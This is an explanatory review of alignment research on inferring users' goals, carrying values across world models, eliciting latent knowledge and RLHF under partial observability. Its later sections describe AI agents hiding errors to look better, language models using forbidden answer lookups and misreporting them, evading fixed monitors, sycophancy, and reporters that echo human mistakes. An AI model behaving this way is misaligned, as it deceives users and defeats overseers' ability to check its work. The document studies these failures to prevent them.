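A robot can have every feature it needs and still receive a misleading instruction, because the person is mistaken about what it can do. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) gives the example of someone who asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The person wants good tea leaves but doesn't say so, and the robot would use the poor leaves closest to hand. The person also suggests that the robot fetch a ladder, climb it, take the good leaves from the cupboard and make the tea, but the robot can't climb ladders.

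The plan is still useful as evidence. The robot works out what the person expects to be true at the end: there is tea, it is made from good leaves, and the robot has used a ladder. Everything the person wants must be somewhere on this list, although some items may only be side effects. If the robot can achieve the whole list in its own way, it does so without asking anything. Otherwise it asks about one item at a time and stops when

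- the person wants something the robot can't achieve
- the robot can't achieve everything the person wants at once
- or it finds a plan that achieves everything the person has said they want, along with everything it hasn't asked about.

The order of the questions depends partly on how well each item would explain the person's plan. The person wouldn't need a ladder to make tea from the nearest leaves, so either the good leaves or the ladder itself was probably part of the goal. Once the person says that the ladder doesn't matter, the robot can get the good leaves some other way and make the tea with them.

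Asking whether the person wants anything else can miss features they care about, because people leave out whatever they take for granted. Nobody would think to specify that the tea should contain water, but they would answer if the robot asked whether they would mind tea without it.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on 25 standard planning problems, five of each type.

| Type of problem | Average number of possible questions | Average number asked |
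|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| Drivers and lorries | 23.4 | 2.8 |
| Lifts | 24.6 | 4.1 |
| Parcel delivery | 12.4 | 6.2 |
| Planetary rovers | 53.4 | 5.9 |

The robot didn't need to ask any questions in 13 of the 25 problems. But these were computer simulations, and the method assumes that the robot knows exactly what the person believes about it. It also assumes that the robot and the person describe the world with the same facts, so a robot with no concept of good leaves couldn't ask about them.

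*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of questioning to situations where actions have uncertain results. It focuses on things a user doesn't ask for because they seem inevitable. For example, a passenger may not tell a self-driving car to let her out on the pavement side, because every taxi driver she has known has done so.

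A user's mistaken beliefs about the agent can also make it impossible for them to agree on a reward. In *Expectation Alignment* (2024), Mechergui and Sreedharan describe a robot with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor mistakes each switch for the other, so she rejects any reward that makes the robot press the safe switch and accepts only rewards that make it press the unsafe one. A suitable reward still exists, as Shapiro and Shachter's proof implies.

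This result depends on the model's assumption that rewards apply to actions. The robot can take no action once it reaches a final state, so the supervisor can reward only pressing a switch. If she could reward the safe state itself, the same reward would be right in both her picture and the robot's. Mechergui and Sreedharan's own solution also focuses on states. The robot tries to infer which states the supervisor expects it to reach or avoid, and asks her when it isn't sure.

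The robot can also try to correct what the person believes about it. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019), 87 people taught a virtual learner to sort objects into bins. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and those in an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. Some learners had no feature for shape. Everyone taught first without feedback and then with a learner that, before they gave each answer, moved towards the bin it expected.

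Without feedback, people greatly overestimated how well the learners that lacked the shape feature understood the outer ring. With feedback, their estimates were much more accurate, but they gave more examples before realising the task was impossible, and the learners' performance got worse. When the learner had the right features but started with a wrong guess about the rule, feedback made the teaching more effective.

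This kind of feedback reveals a missing feature but can't supply it, so it works best alongside a method that can. For example, a car could show its passenger where it plans to stop, and she could tell it that this is a bicycle lane. The signal has to be clear, though. Huang and colleagues also tried a real robot that looked at the bin it expected, and only 9 of 17 people understood what the look meant.

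### A driving test for values

After teaching the agent, the user may want to check whether it has learned the right reward. *Value Alignment Verification* proposes a "driver's test" that needs only a few questions, because the answer to one can determine the answers to many others.

Suppose a passenger weighs punctuality and comfort equally and wants to know whether a car would choose the same route she would.

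| Route | Punctuality | Comfort | Passenger's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Back road | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Coast road | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Hill road | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Let *p* and *c* be the weights the car gives to punctuality and comfort. She asks two questions:

- Does it prefer the motorway to the back road? If so, 5*p* + 5*c* > 7*p* + 2*c*, so *c* is more than 2/3 of *p*.
- Does it prefer the motorway to the coast road? If so, 5*p* + 5*c* > 2*p* + 7*c*, so *p* is more than 2/3 of *c*.

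She doesn't need to ask about the hill road, because the car would prefer the motorway to it as long as *c* is more than 3/5 of *p*, and the first answer already guarantees this. Similarly, a short test can cover a large number of possible rides. In a driving simulation with a simulated user, one test classified every reward correctly with six questions chosen from 100 comparisons.

This reasoning works only if the car's reward is a weighted sum of the passenger's features. Suppose the car also gives itself 3 points for saving energy on the hill road and none on the other routes. If it weighs punctuality and comfort equally, it answers both questions correctly, because neither involves energy. But it scores the motorway at 10 and the hill road at 8 + 3 = 11, so it takes the hill road.

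The reverse case, where the car lacks one of the user's features, is less of a problem for the test. The car then behaves as though it gave that feature a weight of zero, which a suitable question will reveal.

The researchers defend the assumption of shared features partly by pointing out that robots can now detect missing features and ask people to teach them. These methods add the person's features to the robot's list, but in the hill road example, the car has an extra feature that the passenger doesn't know about and has no reason to ask about. They also note that a test based on approximate features can still be useful. Their test was 72% accurate in a small pilot with real people's preferences. People may answer inconsistently or care about things outside the listed features, and we can't tell from the pilot which of these caused the errors.

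The paper also gives a two-question test that doesn't require the person and the robot to share features. They must still describe the world with the same set of states, and the tester must be able to build any environment and see everything the robot would do in it.

### Do language models already have the concepts?

A designer might hope to skip much of this teaching by using a language model, since its training data includes a lot of human writing about coffee, laptops and carsickness. Merker and colleagues tested part of this idea by adding four irrelevant features to their simulation: the distances from an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker pen. They used GPT-5.2 to select the relevant features before the robot chose its questions. With this filter, the robot's questions still performed at least as well as questions about random features.

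But the researchers asked GPT-5.2 what "a typical human" would consider necessary, and told it to leave out anything doubtful. Their simulated users didn't care about the four extra objects, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a user cares about unusual things. If the bowl were an heirloom, the filter could remove it from the list before the robot could ask about it.

The system that edits features in words has the same weakness. Its designers report that it handles widely shared preferences easily but fails with personal or counterintuitive ones. GPT-4o scored poorly when it had to rewrite the whole list at once, which suggests that a model's general knowledge isn't enough without a good procedure for using it. But GPT-4o was an old model by October 2026, and a newer one might do better.

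A model could learn about a particular user by asking questions. A car with a good language model would probably not need to be taught about bicycle lanes, but it would still have to find out from its passenger that bends in the road make her ill. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) notes that language models often answer immediately instead of asking. It adapts Mechergui and Sreedharan's problem into a test of four models, which have to spot differences between the user's picture of a task and the agent's, then ask questions that reveal the user's real goal.

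## Can a user's values be carried into a different model of the world?

Shapiro and Shachter's proof sets the reward for each situation the agent can perceive equal to the user's expected utility in that situation, so somebody has to know what each situation means for the user. Engineers who write a car's features by hand can usually work this out, because "time to impact" means the same thing to them and the passenger. But a car might learn its own model of traffic from millions of hours of video and describe each moment with 10,000 numbers that no engineer can interpret. The numbers may contain everything that matters to the passenger, but nobody can say how they relate to what she wants.

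Teaching the car one missing feature would leave the rest of its model unchanged, but the two models considered here may share hardly any parts. Researchers call the set of things and states that a model recognises its *ontology*, and ask whether a utility function written for one ontology can still guide an agent that uses another.

### When an agent replaces its own model

The problem can arise even for a single agent. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. When the agent adopts quantum physics, where atoms are neither basic nor clearly defined, its goal no longer refers to anything in its model. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*.

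A designer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which don't depend on what the agent believes. De Blanc rejects this because people want changes in the world, and an agent with such a goal may tamper with its readings.

De Blanc's alternative is to translate the states of the new model into states of the old one. Both models have a finite number of hidden states. In each, the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state, and the state determines the probabilities of what the agent senses. A computer program searches for two tables of probabilities. The first, *φ*, turns each new state into a mixture of old states, and the second translates in the other direction. A good pair of tables meets two requirements:

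- If we translate a state into the other model, take an action there and translate the result back, we get roughly what the first model predicts for that action.
- A state and its translation lead the agent to expect roughly the same sensor readings.

The program adjusts the tables to make the total mismatch as small as it can. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states in its mixture:

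*U*(new state) = Σ *φ*(old state given new state) × *U*(old state).

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The table shows the best translation the program found and the utilities that translation gives for de Blanc's goal and for a user who valued the four old cells at 0, 2, 6 and 10.

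| New cell | Translation into old cells | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility if the old cells were worth 0, 2, 6 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cell 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | cell 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | half cell 2, half cell 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | cell 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | cell 4 | 1 | 10 |

De Blanc's goal carries over perfectly because the right end looks different from everywhere else. The middle of the corridor translates less exactly. An agent that moves right from new cell 3 always arrives in new cell 4. But if we translate cell 3 into the old model, move right there and translate back, we get a 36% chance of cell 4, a 50% chance of the right end and a 14% chance of not having moved.

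The value of 4 for the middle cell is a compromise that the user never chose. If the user valued old cell 3 for its window, new cell 3 should be worth 6 if it has the window and perhaps nothing if it doesn't. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The program also found different translations from different starting points, and de Blanc reports the best of ten runs. The method weights mismatches in movement and in sensor readings equally, and a different weighting might give a different translation.

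The method also uses only the behavior of states, not their names, so it can confuse two states that behave alike. For example, suppose a car's old model allows a passenger to be either pleased or disappointed for the whole ride, and neither state affects anything the car senses. A translation that swaps the two would score exactly as well as the correct one but would reverse her utility.

More importantly for a user and an agent, de Blanc assumes that both models have the same sensors and actions. A passenger and a car don't have the same sensors, so the second requirement can't be applied to them. De Blanc leaves the case where an agent's sensors change as an open problem.

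### Values about things that may not exist

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, treats the user and the agent as having separate models of the world. People mostly care about things they infer, such as cars, trees and other people's happiness, rather than the light that reaches their eyes. These are *hidden variables*, or latent variables, which are parts of a model that explain observations but are not themselves observed. For example, someone may hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily, even if they never find out, because they care about the friend's happiness rather than their own belief about it.

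A hidden variable is part of someone's model of the world, and that model can be wrong. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. An agent that adopts this person's model will make bad predictions, but if it keeps its own model, it has no variable for the ghosts' happiness. The *pointers problem* is to work out what, if anything, the variables in a person's model correspond to in the world or in another model.

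The same thing can happen with ordinary requests. Suppose a passenger asks an electric car to change gear gently, but the car has no gears to change. If she wants a smooth ride, the car can translate her request into a limit on jerkiness. If she wants to spare the gearbox, there is nothing to protect. The right translation depends on why she cared about gears, which the car can't tell from her request.

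Wentworth doesn't think every concept is in this position. Trees form a pattern that occurs in many places, and examining one tree helps predict what others will be like. An alien with a very different model could notice this too.

In a review of Wentworth's post, Vanessa Kosoy replies that the puzzle comes partly from treating the user's model as fixed. People learn, so they must be able to consider many hypotheses about the world and apply their values under each one. Kosoy proposes starting with a basic model that leaves a lot open, and admitting a more detailed hypothesis only if it comes with a map from its states to those of the basic model. For example, a passenger's basic model might contain only "well" and "ill". One hypothesis could explain illness by the inner ear and another by what she had for lunch, but both would include a rule for when she counts as ill, so her utility would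 apply under either.

The proposal avoids de Blanc's crisis by supplying the translations in advance. However, the basic model can never change, so the proposal works only if that model is general enough to fit whatever the world turns out to be like. It also does not say who would write the map for a hypothesis that no person understands.

Kosoy wants the agent to adopt the user's initial beliefs as well as the user's utility, so that relying on it makes sense from the user's point of view. According to Kosoy, the agent can still do better than the user because it has different sensors and actions, including access to a computer that lets it consider more hypotheses. Its different sensors also make it hard to align.

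### Asking the agent what it knows

If people can't read the agent's model, they might train the agent to answer questions about it. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), examines whether such training would produce honest answers. In its example, a building called the SmartVault protects a diamond. An AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each of many complicated plans, then carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. One such plan might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera.

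To predict that video correctly, the system must in some way represent both the picture and the theft. Christiano and colleagues therefore suppose that designers add a *reporter*, a second part that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The designers train the reporter on cases where people are confident of the answer.

Training could produce at least two kinds of reporter. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into human concepts. For example, if the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks whether they are inside the vault. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

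| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Can people label this case correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| Clumsy theft | empty pedestal | no | no | yes |
| Theft hidden by a picture | diamond | no | yes | no |

The two reporters differ only on the cases in the bottom row, which are missing from the training data because people can't label them correctly. Training therefore doesn't favour the translator over the simulator. If people mislabel even a few of the training cases, training favours the simulator, which reproduces their mistakes.

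Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that would work in every case they can imagine. They propose a method, try to describe a situation in which it would produce a bad reporter, and then revise it. One idea is to have a human operator run the vault, try to fool the human observers, and then supply the correct labels. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that simulates this observer will give wrong answers in training, but one that simulates an observer who checks all 100 will answer correctly. That second reporter could still give wrong answers later if the AI exploits a fact about transistors that no person knows.

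People could use AI assistants to learn more, but acquiring all the predictor's knowledge in a form they understand might take far more computation than training the predictor did. They could also adopt the predictor's model outright, but it might have no variable for "diamond", so they would still have to translate that concept into the model's terms.

Another approach is to penalise properties that human simulators have and direct translators lack. Christiano and colleagues found a way for each of these penalties to fail.

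| What the designers penalise | Why this might favour the translator | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. | Translation can become more complex as the predictor's model grows, while simulating a person does not. |
| Computing time | A simulator has to reason through the whole human model to answer one question. | That reasoning may be quick enough in the cases used for training. |
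| Using late stages of the prediction | A simulator needs the finished video. | Once a thief has disabled the camera, the reporter can tell early on that people won't notice a theft. |
| Working with many different predictors | A translator fits only one predictor. | A simulator can check which predictor it has and give nonsense answers with any other. |

The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for new ideas, and its *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters for giving more varied answers, since a simulator tends to answer the same way whenever the video looks the same. But a bad reporter could still earn this reward by picking at random from the possibilities a person would consider consistent with the video.

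These counterexamples show only that a method could fail. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that even the simplest training would produce an honest reporter, because the predictor already has to understand the situation and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer. They want a method that always works because they fear that one that works on today's systems could fail suddenly on more capable ones. They also ask only for correct answers to clear questions about concrete facts, which excludes questions about ghosts and missing gearboxes. This approach assumes, as *Prizes for ELK proposals* states, that the person's model and the predictor's both reflect some underlying reality and that some map between them exists.

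### Concepts that another model must contain

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove that such a map exists under certain conditions. They consider two parties who make the same predictions about some observations but may explain them with different hidden variables.

Suppose a road is either tarmac or gravel all the way along, and a car takes a noise reading on each of two separate stretches. A tarmac stretch gives a reading of 1 or 2, and a gravel stretch gives 3 or 4, with equal chances. The passenger thinks in terms of tarmac and gravel. Her variable has two properties:

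- *Redundancy*: either reading alone is enough to identify the surface.
- *Mediation*: once we know the surface, the first reading doesn't help us predict the second.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both properties a *natural latent*. Suppose the car explains the readings with its own hidden variable, and we know only that this variable satisfies mediation. Their theorem implies that the car's variable must determine whether the road is tarmac or gravel.

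If one value of the car's variable left both surfaces possible, then given that value, the first reading could be 1 and the second could be 3. Because the readings are independent once we know the car's variable, these two results would sometimes occur together. But the road is never tarmac on one stretch and gravel on the other, so the car's variable can't have such a value. Some function of that variable therefore gives the passenger's answer, even if the car has no concept of gravel and its variable contains much other information.

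Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. If the user's variable satisfies mediation and every possible agent's variable determines it, then it must satisfy redundancy. An agent could use the first reading as its hidden variable. This choice satisfies mediation because once we know the first reading, learning it again tells us nothing more about the second. The user's variable must therefore be a function of the first reading alone and, by the same argument, of the second reading alone.

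Few real concepts meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure in *bits* how far a concept falls short. One bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether most of the flips were heads, then flips it 1,000 more times. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, seeing the second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether the first was mostly heads. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most twice that uncertainty, about 0.12 bits.

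Temperature is a more useful example. Any moderately large portion of a gas gives nearly the same estimate of it, and once we know the temperature, the detailed states of two well-separated portions are nearly independent. The same can be true of everyday categories. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives the example of two random samples of 1,000 dogs each. We can estimate what dogs are generally like from either sample, and once we know that, one sample gives us little more information about the other.

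### How demanding the conditions are

Nausea doesn't meet the redundancy condition if the only observations are the car's measurements of the ride. In the earlier figures, passengers got sick on 40% of jerky rides. Knowing a ride was jerky therefore leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty about whether the passenger was sick, almost as much as a coin toss. An aligned reward can still exist, because it requires only her average utility after each kind of ride. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the car's own variables contain her nausea.

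Tampering causes a different problem, because it can make the redundancy condition fail just when people most need an honest translation. Suppose that when the vault's camera shows a diamond, the diamond is missing one time in 1,000. The camera then leaves only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there, so the diamond's presence seems to meet the condition almost perfectly. But an agent that searches for plans that look good on camera could make that rare case common.

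The theorem also requires the two parties to make the same predictions, and it can fail if their predictions differ even slightly by a standard measure. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), an earlier post on the theory, gives a counterexample. One observer is almost certain that a cable carries a million-bit message unchanged from end to end. A second is almost certain that the cable is broken, so its two ends are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. Their predictions differ by only about 50 bits on the standard measure, but the first observer's natural latent is the entire message and the second's is empty.

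Some readers of *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* replied that concepts should behave this way, because the observers believe very different things about the cable, and a short scientific paper can rightly change how researchers divide up their subject. The post also describes a possible repair, choosing the natural latents differently. With this change, the observers' variables still differ by about a million bits, but the observers disagree by only about 100 bits on what each value implies about the messages. In a more general version of this result, the limit on the disagreement gets weaker as the number of observations grows.

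It is also unclear how many of an agent's concepts will resemble a person's. Wentworth and Lorell are fairly optimistic, because babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests they have already picked out most of the things a word could mean, and because researchers have found many recognisable concepts inside neural networks. Christiano and colleagues were more cautious in 2021. They saw some familiar structure in large language models but also much that was unfamiliar, and thought that models might become harder to understand as they surpassed human abilities. Both views could be right about different parts of the same model. For example, a car may well have an equivalent of "gravel" but not of "a pleasant ride".

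Even when the passenger and the car share a concept, the theorem shows only that a translation exists. They still have to find it, and if they judge each candidate by whether its answers look right to the passenger, they may choose the human simulator.

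## What happens when the user judges the agent only by what the user can see?

A passenger who sleeps while her car passes within a few inches of a lorry might still give the ride five stars. The car sensed more of the ride than she did, but if it learns from her ratings, it will learn that such rides are good.

The most common way to train an agent on people's judgements is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which the agent maximises a reward learned from people's choices between pairs of results. Developers have used it for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case from 2017 in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared on video to be grasping it, so people approved of the wrong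 behaviour.

### The return the user believes in

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns in such cases. Let *s* be everything that happens during a task, and let *G*(*s*) be its *return*, the total reward the user would give it if she knew all the facts. She sees only some observations, *o*, and forms beliefs about what happened. If *B*(*s*′ given *o*) is the probability she gives to a possible course of events *s*′, then she judges the task by its *observed return*:

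observed return of *s* = Σ *B*(*s*′ given *o*) × *G*(*s*′),

where the sum runs over every *s*′. RLHF treats her judgements as if she had seen everything. With enough comparisons it learns the observed return, up to a constant, and trains the agent to maximise that instead of *G*.

The observed return averages over facts that the user doesn't know but the agent may know very well, so the agent may be able to exploit them. Shapiro and Shachter's formula looks similar, but it averages over facts the agent doesn't know and therefore can't exploit.

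For example, suppose a user asks an assistant to install a program. Success is worth 5 points to her and failure −5. She sees only a log, which normally reports errors and prints nothing after a success. When the log is clean, she believes there is a 0.8 chance that the installation worked. A failure that leaves a clean log therefore scores

(0.8 × 5) + (0.2 × −5) = 3,

and so does a real success. Suppose the assistant can choose between three methods:

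- a careful installation with the normal log, which works 90% of the time
- a hasty installation that hides any errors, which works 50% of the time
- a careful installation with a long log that proves it worked, which costs her 2 points to read after a success.

| Method | True return | Observed return if she trusts a clean log 80% | Observed return if she trusts it 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, normal log | 4 | 2.2 | −0.5 |
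| Hasty, errors hidden | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Careful, long log | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Training produces an assistant that hides its errors if the user is fairly trusting, and one that wastes her time with long logs if she is more sceptical. No fixed level of trust leads training to select the best method, because she scores a clean log higher than an error unless she is certain that a clean log means failure.

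The user could rate all three methods correctly if she knew which one the assistant was using. If the log is clean, a careful installation has certainly succeeded, but a hasty one has only a 50% chance of having succeeded. Lang and colleagues show that the observed return matches the true return on average if the user knows the agent's policy and reasons perfectly about it, but they consider these conditions unrealistic.

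### Looking better and proving too much

A user can overestimate some results and underestimate others. Averaged over everything a policy might lead to,

observed return = true return + overestimate − underestimate.

If RLHF prefers a policy whose true return is lower than the best policy's, that policy has a higher observed return. The user must therefore overestimate it more than the best policy, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues prove this for cases where the same events always produce the same observations. They call the first *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the agent makes its results look better than they are. They call the second *overjustification*, meaning that the agent gives up real value to keep the user from underestimating its results.

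In the example, the user does not overestimate the normal careful method but overestimates the hasty method by 4 points, because half of its installations are failures that the user scores as 3 instead of −5. The long log leads to neither kind of error, but it loses more points than the reassurance is worth. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

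The agent can develop either fault without intending to. Training strengthens whatever behavior scores well, which can include hiding bad luck or giving something up to make good luck visible.

### Evidence from language models

Rewarding an agent only for what the user can see can teach it to break rules out of sight. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, trained three small language models to answer questions using a search tool. The models could also look up the correct answers, which the rules forbade, but their reward depended only on the final answer. Before training, they broke this rule on less than 1% of questions. Afterwards they broke it on more than 99%, and on 5% to 15% they falsely presented what they had looked up as the result of an ordinary search.

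Training did not make the models more deceptive in every task. In a role-playing task where they had a mistake or a hidden motive to admit, the deception rate rose from 88% to 93% for one model but fell from 81% to 77% and from 69% to 31% for the other two.

Li and colleagues then added a second model, a monitor that read the agent's whole record and earned reward for pointing out deception. A third model checked the monitor's claims before the agent lost points. Use of the forbidden answers fell to zero, and the agents answered 38% to 47% of questions correctly without them, compared with 16% to 33% before any training. The monitor had to keep learning, because agents often found ways around a fixed one. A monitor smaller than the agent also worked. This remedy bases the agent's rating partly on information the user can't see, so it needs a complete record of what the agent did.

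Reward-seeking may make a model's honesty depend on what it believes its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in training. The researchers taught some copies that their grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leadership wanted honesty, and taught others the reverse. In tests of promise-breaking and false reporting, these beliefs made little difference to the early version's honesty but a large difference to the late version's.

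Training on ratings can also make answers both more pleasing and more misleading. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of a model's answers got the top satisfaction score after RLHF. But on one benchmark, Marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a related problem, in which people's preferences bias the learned reward and the model comes to agree with users uncritically.

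Some bad ratings have causes other than a false belief about what happened. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined the PRISM dataset and found that identical content had received ratings across the entire scale. The paper suggests that people may have no real preference about a routine answer or a standard greeting. Lang and colleagues' model allows for random choices but assumes that a stable return underlies them. They call their assumptions about people optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad.

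### Working back from the user's beliefs

If the learning program knows what the user believed, it can correct for it. In the installation example, the user's choices show that she values a clean log 8 points above an error. Let *S* be the value of success and *F* the value of failure. A clean log is worth 0.8*S* + 0.2*F* to her, so the difference is

(0.8*S* + 0.2*F*) − *F* = 0.8 × (*S* − *F*) = 8.

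The program can conclude that success is worth 10 points more than failure, which is correct.

This calculation assumes that she minds a hidden failure as much as a visible one. Suppose the program doesn't know this, and let *S* be the value of a success and *H* the value of a hidden failure. If we keep a visible failure at −5, the program can infer from her ratings only that 0.8*S* + 0.2*H* = 3. The true values, *S* = 5 and *H* = −5, fit this equation, but so do *S* = 1 and *H* = 11. An agent trained on the second pair would try to fail and hide it. If she could confirm that one installation had worked, her rating of it would give the program *S*, and the program could then solve for *H*.

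Lang and colleagues give two general conditions for inferring the return from the user's choices. The program must have a correct model of what she believes after each observation, and her choices must fit only one return, up to an added constant. When these conditions hold, small mistakes about her beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. For example, if the program used 75% instead of 80% for how often she trusts clean logs, it would estimate the difference between success and failure at 10.7 points instead of 10.

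They tested this in four simulated installation tasks. Ordinary RLHF did not find the best policy in any of them, but a program given the simulated user's beliefs found it in three. One of those successes was due to luck, since other returns also fitted the user's choices. They also warn that a return that fits the choices can lead to a worse policy than ordinary RLHF would produce.

People don't work out a probability for every possible course of events, so Lang and Forré use a simpler model of belief. In their model, the user notices certain features and adds up how much she likes or dislikes each one, weighted by how strongly she believes it was present. For example, a passenger rating two smooth rides, each with a near miss, would score each ride by adding her liking for the smoothness and her dislike of the near miss, each weighted by how strongly she believes it was present.

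| | What happened | What she believes happened | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asleep | smooth ride, near miss | smooth ride | 3 |
| Awake | smooth ride, near miss | smooth ride, near miss | −4 |

A program that uses only what happened has two identical rides with contradictory ratings. If it also has the user's beliefs about what happened, it can infer that a smooth ride is worth 3 to her and a near miss −7, and correct her rating of the first ride to −4. But if she had slept through every near miss, her ratings would contain no information about how much she minds them.

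Lang and Forré prove that the program can recover the true return if everything that might really happen can be described by adding and subtracting, in fixed proportions, the features the user believes she saw. She can miss some faults, as long as she sometimes notices each kind. They give the example of a reviewer who overlooks a security flaw in one piece of code but spots one in another.

Information about the user's values can also settle what her ratings leave open. In another example, a user watches from below as a robot hand tries to press a button, and she cannot distinguish some positions from their mirror images. Her ratings alone can't show whether she values the two differently. Adding the fact that she values mirror images equally leaves only one return function that fits her ratings.

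Nobody can write down all the features a user has in mind. Lang and Forré show that the program can use different features if two conditions hold. Fixed weights must be able to convert its features into hers, both for what happened and for what she believes happened, and only one return must still fit her ratings. They suggest using the internal numbers of a large AI model as the features. In the simplest version, the reward model trains only on what the user saw when she gave her rating, then scores complete records. Ordinary RLHF may instead pair her rating with the full record, including parts she never saw.

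This would not be enough for a user who misses something in plain view, because the AI model might notice it. Lang and Forré suggest telling the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They have not tested either idea, and a model that imitates a person's answers may still represent internally what the person missed. Asking the agent what really happened would avoid modeling the user's beliefs, but the user would again need a way to get an honest answer.

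People's judgements also depend on what they think the agent can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) confirmed this in a study with human participants. For example, a passenger might prefer a clip of a car taking a short mountain road over a clip of it taking a longer, easier route because she assumes the trained car will drive well. If it turns out to handle mountain roads badly, the longer route would have been the better choice. She could not have learned this even from a complete record of both clips.

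### Why an assistant with the same goals might hide things

An agent rewarded for good ratings has an incentive to hide its failures. Emmons and colleagues asked whether an assistant might also hide information when its goal is exactly the same as the user's. In their *partially observable assistance games*, the user and the assistant share a reward that only the user knows, and each may see things the other can't.

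In these games, an assistant can have good reason to reveal its errors. Suppose an installation works half the time, and the user then decides whether to run an experiment that earns 1 point if the installation worked and loses 2 if it didn't. Without a log, running the experiment would lose half a point on average, so the user's best choice is to skip it and earn nothing. With a log, the user runs it only after a success and earns half a point on average. The assistant shares this reward, so it turns the log on.

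Sometimes the assistant does best by showing the user less. Emmons and colleagues say that an action *interferes* with the user's observations if another action would have had the same effects on the world but given the user a more informative signal, in Blackwell's sense. They identify three reasons for the assistant to interfere.

The assistant may interfere because it knows something the user doesn't. Suppose the user is choosing from a list of ten versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which ones will work with the user's other software. If it can't tell the user, it can help by removing the incompatible versions from the list. A user who doesn't know why versions are missing knows less about what is available. But if the user knows that the assistant removes only incompatible versions, and all of them, the shorter list is more useful because it shows which versions will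 work.

This reason disappears if the assistant can message the user, because it can show the full list and say which versions to avoid. It also disappears if the assistant has no private information. The proof for messages assumes that sending and reading them takes no time or effort and that the user understands them. Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter in practice even with assistants that can send text, because reading takes time and people and machines sometimes misunderstand each other.

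The assistant may also interfere to find out what the user wants. Suppose the user is choosing between two computers, both designed for ordinary processing, while the assistant needs to know whether the user prefers machines designed for graphics. The assistant could make one of them look like a graphics machine and see which the user picks. The user might get a slightly worse computer this time, but the assistant could make a better choice later. Messages in both directions remove this incentive, because the user can state the preference. Messages from the assistant alone aren't enough, since the user has the missing information. However, a user whose assistant makes many decisions may find it tiresome to answer a question about each one.

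Finally, the assistant may interfere because the user makes mistakes. Suppose one of two settings is worth either 1 point or 7, with equal probability, and the other is worth nothing. With a full manual, the user knows which setting is better and by how much. With a short summary, the user knows only which is better, so that setting's expected value is 4. In the model, people choose more reliably when more is at stake.

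| What the user reads | Chance of picking the better setting | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full manual | 73% if it is worth 1, 99.9% if it is worth 7 | 3.86 |
| Short summary | 98% | 3.93 |

The summary does slightly better because it keeps the user from choosing carelessly when the difference is small. Neither party has private information here, so messages between them add no information. But the result depends heavily on this model of human error, and Emmons and colleagues did not test it on people.

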